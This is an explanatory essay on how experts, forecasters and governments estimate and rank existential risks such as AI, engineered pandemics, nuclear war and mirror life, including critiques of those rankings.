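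A panel of 272 experts organised by researchers at MIT gave much higher numbers. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But this panel counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. A million deaths is about 1/800 of 10% of humanity, and a financial loss need not involve any deaths, so the same expert could consistently answer 10% to MIT and 0.3% to FRI.

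FRI also surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, as described in its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. According to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. This increase resembles the one in the bioterrorism model described earlier. Neither is much evidence about extinction, which would require about 80,000 times as many deaths as the survey's threshold.

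AI researchers have also estimated the probability of outcomes closer to existential catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania describes a December 2024 survey in which the median was 10%, with a quarter of researchers answering 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more.

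Some experts say that an outcome is possible without estimating its probability. Cribb (2026) reports in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* found that nuclear war and malicious AI could wipe out humanity before 2100. That finding is compatible with a very low probability, such as 0.01%.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

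The experts did worse than the superforecasters at predicting some climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million.

Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than assuming that current trends would continue.

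The experts' better record on AI progress is only weak evidence for their higher estimates of extinction. The groups' estimates still differed sixfold when FRI told them to assume that AGI would arrive, and FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks.

Waiting until 2100 would hardly settle which forecast of extinction from AI was right. If AI causes extinction, no one will be left to check. If it has not done so by then, someone who initially considered the median forecasts of 3% and 0.38% equally likely to be correct should raise their confidence in the lower one only from 50% to 50.7%.

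FRI therefore used a substitute called reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030, which gave forecasters a better score if they correctly predicted what other participants would say. The best scorers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts in the top fifth, of whom there were only five, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% instead of 3%. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. FRI notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so the score may partly measure how well they know each other's opinions.

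In September 2026, FRI launched a dashboard on which language models forecast catastrophic risks. FRI considers the best models close to superforecasters in accuracy, but people can measure that accuracy only on questions with known answers, so it may not carry over to forecasts of extinction either.

### Small probabilities, wording and self-selection

People struggle to estimate the probability of very unlikely events consistently. Between the pre- and post-tournament surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.5%, but their median for extinction from all causes was 1%. Medians need not add up, and the total may include unlisted threats, but the estimates are still far less precise than their two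 or three significant digits suggest.

The format of a question can matter much more. In FRI's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. A commenter on FRI's announcement worried that the experts' high figures for AI might have the same cause. An FRI employee replied that the effect on experts and superforecasters was probably smaller, because most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter pointed out that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates a thousandfold.

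Self-selection may have raised the experts' estimates. FRI recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unconventional ideas.

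*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who came to an event at Harvard to hear about the subject. They answered a version of the question put to researchers in 2023. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but the audience also chose from ranges instead of writing a number, answered a slightly different question, and had seen two more years of AI progress.

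*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base costly policies on such figures, because no validated method produced them. This is a good reason not to treat the tournament's 3% like an insurer's accident rate. But a government that takes no precautions because the 3% is unproven is acting as if the risk were close to zero, which no validated method supports either.

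## How threats are ranked in practice

Governments and funders have to decide which threats to prioritize long before anyone can check the forecasts. Two hypothetical threats show how much that decision can depend on whether the damage is permanent and how the technology spreads. Threat A has a 1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, and each catastrophe has a 1% chance of no recovery. Threat B starts with a 0.005% chance per year, but its hazard rate doubles every 20 years as more people gain access to the technology, and each catastrophe has a 50% chance of no recovery.

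Today A is 200 times as likely as B to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying each threat's yearly chance of catastrophe by the chance of no recovery gives an existential risk of 0.01% a year from A and 0.0025% from B, so A's risk is still four times B's. B's yearly risk equals A's after 40 years, and its cumulative risk equals A's after about 67.

| Period | Existential risk from A | From B | From B if its growth stops after 20 years |
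|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 30 years | 0.30% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| 50 years | 0.50% | 0.34% | 0.22% |
| 100 years | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.47% |

Over a century, B carries more than twice as much existential risk as A if it keeps growing, but less than half as much if it stops growing after 20 years. The two risks are equal if B stops growing after about 48 years. Ranking them therefore requires forecasting how long the technology will keep spreading.

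The chance of no recovery matters just as much. If A's chance of no recovery were 3% instead of 1%, A would pose about a 3% existential risk over the century and rank first even if B never stopped growing.

### Ord's estimates

The best-known published ranking is Ord's table in *The Precipice*, which gives his personal estimates for the next hundred years:

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe |
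|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
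| All risks | 1 in 6 |

These figures already include the chance of no recovery, which is why nuclear war ranks so low. Rodriguez's estimate implies a 32% chance of a US–Russian nuclear war over a century. Together with Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, this would mean that only about one such war in 300 does permanent damage. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he knew of no scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could end civilisation for good.

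Diffusion has more effect on Ord's view of engineered pandemics. He expects language models to speed up the spread of biotechnology to less skilled people unless developers remove the relevant abilities from the models.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If so, engineered pandemics could be a greater risk than AI, because his estimates for the two differ only threefold. Nuclear war could not overtake engineered pandemics, because two threefold errors cannot close the 33-fold gap between them. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post, expresses doubt that anyone can know these risks to within a factor of three. If each estimate could be off by a factor of ten, much less of the ranking would be secure.

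The post also calls the AI entry ambiguous. It might cover only systems that pursue their own goals, or it might also cover systems that obey a malicious owner, make catastrophic mistakes or destabilise nuclear deterrence. If Ord meant only the first kind, his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher than 1 in 10.

By the time of the talk, Ord thought that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new numbers, because the old ones were rounded and none of the risks had moved very far. His reasons were:

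- **Climate change.** Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C.
- **Nuclear war.** Russia had invaded Ukraine, a new arms race looked likely, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.
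- **Pandemics.** Scientists had developed Covid vaccines within a year, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic.
- **AI.** Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies had joined the race.

Lower emissions reduced climate risk, whereas the narrower temperature range showed that the risk had always been smaller than thought. In the online discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, one participant conceded that, after an unusually long spell of record heat, "mixed" might describe climate better too.

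### Government assessments

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk, to be repeated every ten years. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction. It requires expert estimates of cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. A would still rank above B over that period. The assessment must also address whether the risk is likely to rise or fall significantly within ten years, which could reveal B's growth.

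The government commissioned the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), from RAND. It reviewed six threats but did not rank them in a single order. Instead, it compared how far the harm would reach and how good the evidence was. Its summary table covers consequences, likelihood and evidence, but has no column for the chance of recovery. The report does treat the collapse of civilisation as a possible route to extinction, and notes that researchers poorly understand how societies recover.

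Ranking the threats in a single list would be difficult because some likelihoods are much more uncertain than others. Willis and colleagues put the yearly probability of a supervolcanic eruption at 0.0067%, or about one eruption every 15,000 years. An asteroid about three kilometres across, large enough to cause global devastation, hits Earth roughly every ten million years. Published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. For AI, Willis and colleagues considered the likelihood deeply uncertain and gave no figure.

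Diffusion is part of the assessment's forecast for the coming decade. Willis and colleagues expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall, and the risk from the other four threats to rise because of human activity. They named the pace and nature of technological change as one of four main drivers.

National risk registers cover shorter periods. The UK's National Risk Register plots threats by likelihood and impact, over two years for malicious acts and five years for accidents and natural hazards. In its 2023 edition, the top band for deaths started at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people in Britain would score the same for deaths as one that killed everybody. Over five years, A has a 4.9% chance of causing a catastrophe and B has a 0.03% chance. On the register, A would rank among the country's most serious risks and B would fall in the lowest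 likelihood band.

That is reasonable for officials deciding what emergency services need next year, but it gives them no reason to slow B's spread while they still can. The government now analyses slower, chronic risks separately.

According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), the factors for selecting risks to manage under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI include the speed and size of a harm and whether it would be difficult or impossible to reverse. Ord's table, by contrast, excludes any harm that people can reverse.

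### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Grant-makers and career advisers want to know where an extra dollar or an extra researcher would do the most good, and the largest risk may not be the answer. Many in the effective altruism movement, including 80,000 Hours, multiply three factors:

- scale: the good done by solving 1% of the problem
- tractability: the percentage of the problem solved by a 1% increase in resources
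- neglectedness: the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources

Threats can be ranked by how much good an extra dollar does. Suppose one threat carries a 3% existential risk and already receives $1 billion a year, while another carries a 0.1% risk and receives $10 million. If doubling the budget would cut either risk by a tenth, an extra $10 million would reduce the first by about 0.003 percentage points and the second by 0.01. The extra money would therefore do about three times as much good if spent on the smaller risk.

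The same reasoning applies when a large donor leaves. After work on nuclear peace lost 45% of its funding, each new dollar increased the budget by 1.8 times the percentage it would have before. If the work remained equally tractable, a new donor could do 1.8 times as much good with the same gift.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord's estimates bear only on scale. The post also suggests that if his high figure for unforeseen risks is right, general work such as improving how institutions make decisions may deserve more support than it gets, because nobody can prepare for unforeseen risks one by one.

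*The Precipice* adds that, other things being equal, people should give priority to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. A sharp risk is unlikely to produce a smaller disaster first as a warning. Threat A gives plenty of warning, since people recover from 99% of its catastrophes, while half of Threat B's are permanent. But warnings help only if people act on them. Ord had expected Covid to cause at least a brief panic about future pandemics, and was disappointed by how little Britain and the United States spent.

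### Six threats compared

The table below combines these assessments with evidence from earlier sections:

| Threat | Direction of the hazard | Actors able to cause it | Chance of no recovery | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Level or falling | None | About 10% | Good: craters and surveys of the sky |
| Supervolcano | Level | None | About 1.5% | Good for past eruptions, weaker for global effects |
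| Nuclear war | Rising | Nine countries | 2% to 7% | Good for direct effects, disputed for nuclear winter |
| Climate change | Rising, though the worst cases look less likely | Billions contribute, none could do it alone | No usable estimate | Good for the next few decades, weak for tipping points |
| Engineered pandemic | Rising | Unknown, perhaps none yet | 1% to 33% | Poor |
| AI | Probably rising | A few leading developers, with open models months behind | 18% to 25% | Very poor |

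The figures in the fourth column are rough. For asteroids and supervolcanoes, they are Ord's estimates divided by the frequencies from Willis and colleagues. For nuclear war, pandemics and AI, they are the ratios of extinction to catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which leave out permanent collapse and lock-in.

The threats that Ord ranks highest have the weakest evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give any probability for AI, because they would need separate evidence that a failure would happen, that it would spread, that people would fail to stop it, and that they would fail to recover. Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and more research where it isn't. That makes sense for research budgets, but a government that waits for good evidence on engineered pandemics before planning might not get it until after an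 attack.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Some of the scientists had been working towards a mirror cell before they changed their minds.

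The scientists argued that immune systems detect and destroy bacteria using molecules whose shapes must fit together, and that many of these would fit a mirror bacterium badly. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not attack it either. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water with little to stop it. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts to make them.

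Irreversible release is central to this case because a mirror bacterium that established itself in the wild would reproduce, and no one could collect every copy. The scientists did not trust built-in safeguards, such as making the organism depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, because someone could remove them. Creating the first mirror cell would be extremely difficult, but growing more from a sample would not, so the number of people able to produce mirror bacteria could rise sharply soon after the first success.

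"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. A five-year risk register would therefore give mirror life a probability of about zero. But restraint is easiest during those years, because only a few laboratories would have to agree and none would have to give up anything it already has.

Critics of the warning objected that mirror bacteria might starve, since most food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no handedness, and that a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium could live largely on light and carbon dioxide. Nobody has tested a whole mirror organism against an immune system, which would require making the organism, so that part of the argument rests on experiments with mirror molecules.

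Researchers also disagree about where work on mirror-image biology should stop. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. The 2024 warning did not oppose this work. But a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would both help drug makers and be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a distant danger does not justify halting mirror-image molecular biology.

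Scientists discussed possible limits on mirror life at meetings in Paris and Manchester during 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Governments and companies can ignore that recommendation. Still, mirror life is about as favourable a case for early action as one could expect, because few laboratories are capable of the work and most of the benefits are available by a safer route. Neither condition holds for advanced AI, which many companies already sell.

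### What the rankings recommend, and what it costs

Rankings that give weight to permanence and spread usually lead to advice to act before a capability spreads, delay some technologies while speeding up defences, and build resilience.

The better argument for halving B's hazard rate early is that doing so may be impossible by year 80. A few laboratories can agree not to build a technology, but thousands of people who already have it probably can't agree not to use it. The reduction in risk alone is a weaker argument for acting early. Halving the rate from today would cut B's existential risk over the century from 2.2% to 1.1%, but halving it only from year 80 would still cut the risk to about 1.7%, because more than half of the danger comes in the last 20 years.

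Early precautions will usually look like a waste, because even without them the chance that B causes no catastrophe in a century is more than 95%. Some precautions also do harm. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, warn that governments often use a threat to justify emergency powers and then keep them. They cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where executives had more emergency powers, after controlling for the severity of the disaster.

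Bostrom proposes delaying some technologies while speeding up defences, an approach called differential technology development. If B's spread started 20 years later, its risk over the century would fall from 2.2% to 1.1%. But the delay would also postpone any good the technology would have done. If the technology would have ended threat A, a 20-year delay would add about 0.2 percentage points of risk from A, much less than the 1.1 points it removes from B. Some patients may also die waiting for a new treatment, and a calculation of existential risk doesn't count those deaths.

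Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years ahead which technologies will be dangerous. They also question whether adjusting the speed of many connected technologies is easier than banning the worst. As a precedent for a ban, they cite the 1976 convention against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed further research. But a ban requires the same foresight, and countries have to enforce it. The two approaches can also work together. For example, the proposals on mirror life would forbid creating mirror cells but allow research on mirror molecules.

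Speeding up defences is easier to agree on. Ord recommends equipment that reads all the genetic material in a sample, which could detect a new disease in waste water before anyone has symptoms. He also recommends better air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light in shared buildings. These measures require little of the public and don't help attackers. Installing and running them costs money, but they would also reduce colds and flu, which would recover part of the cost even if no catastrophe threatened.

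Resilience helps against several threats at once. Halving the chance of no recovery for both A and B would reduce existential risk over the century by about 1.6 percentage points, a larger reduction than from halving the hazard rate of either one. The chance of no recovery would probably be harder to halve for B, whose worst cases may leave nobody to help. Food stocks and backup equipment need money every year, and a stockpile that suits a nuclear winter may be of little use in a pandemic. For AI, Willis and colleagues list no measures for response and recovery because the possible outcomes are so uncertain.

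### Hidden values

Cremer and Kemp mainly object that rankings of existential risk present one group's values as if they were facts. They call the dominant view the techno-utopian approach, which combines the aim of maximizing total well-being, the belief that enhanced successors to humans could have better lives than ours, and a strong priority for the distant future. They point out that Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. His definition would put a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without much new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

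Ord leaves open what humanity's "potential" is and wants people to decide after they have made the world safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that one can't identify threats to that potential without first deciding what it includes. They propose studying the probability of extinction and of global catastrophe separately from the ethics of either, and letting a much wider public decide which risks are worth taking.

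Separating the two would make disagreements clearer, but the ranking would still depend on values, because counting only extinctions, or only deaths, is also a choice about what matters. The American law avoids arguments about utopia by defining existential risk as extinction, but this leaves out a permanent world dictatorship, which most people would dread. Values affect some entries more than others. People with very different ideals can agree that an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be terrible, but they may not agree that a halt in technological progress would be.

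### Threats that interact

A list of separate threats can mislead because one disaster may cause or worsen another. Cremer and Kemp give the example of cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. This might be fairly safe until a nuclear war stopped the spraying, and then the warming it had masked would return very quickly. They would ask how much climate change adds to the overall risk of extinction, and they think it is naive to ask whether it could kill everyone on its own.

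Counting a threat's indirect effects can change its ranking considerably. Ord's direct estimate for climate change is 0.1%. If warming also made all the other risks 2% greater, by straining governments and causing conflict, it would add about 0.3 percentage points to his total of one in six. That is about three times its direct effect, and it would move climate change well above nuclear war's direct figure.

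Ord discusses such "risk factors", and Willis and colleagues name interactions between hazards as one of the main drivers of risk. We can still rank threats by how much total risk would fall if each disappeared, but these amounts may add up to more than the total. If a catastrophe requires both a food crisis and a war, preventing either would prevent it, so its full risk is counted under both. This is fine for deciding what to work on next, but it makes a table of each threat's share of the total meaningless. Almost nobody has measured the interactions, which is a harder problem, and my 2% figure is invented.

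### False precision and neglected disasters

Numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. Cremer and Kemp note that news reports often treat Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction, although it also covers collapse and dystopia. The Generalist's podcast page *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* describes it as the odds of a "civilization-ending catastrophe", which leaves out lock-in. Cremer and Kemp also object that speculative threats gain an advantage because nobody can rule them out. They say a field searching for a single hazard able to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction", and suggest ignoring threats below some threshold of plausibility.

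A threshold would help exclude the wildest claims, but someone would have to decide whether mirror life or advanced AI meets it, using the same judgement that produces the numbers. Without numbers, though, two people who both call a risk "serious" may differ a hundredfold in how likely they think it is without noticing. It is fairer to trust only the gaps in Ord's table that are much larger than the likely errors, and to check whether a decision would change if the estimates were ten times lower.

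The last criticism is that a focus on permanent loss neglects disasters that people would survive. Over a century, A has a 63% chance of causing at least one global catastrophe, and B only about 4%. B still ranks first if only permanent losses count. If recoverable catastrophes count too, B ranks first only for someone who considers a permanent loss at least 80 times as bad as a recoverable one. Parfit would have readily accepted that ratio. Someone who gives little weight to people not yet born might reject it, because a catastrophe that kills a billion people kills an eighth as many present people as extinction would.

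Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody understands history well enough to say which catastrophes would leave the long-term future unharmed. If they are right, even people who care only about permanent losses should worry more about disasters that seem recoverable. Supporters of the rankings can answer that much of the work, such as cleaning the air and monitoring disease, protects against both kinds of disaster. The two priorities still compete when money is short and the measures differ, for example when funders must choose between treating a disease that is killing people now and preventing the creation of an organism that may never exist.
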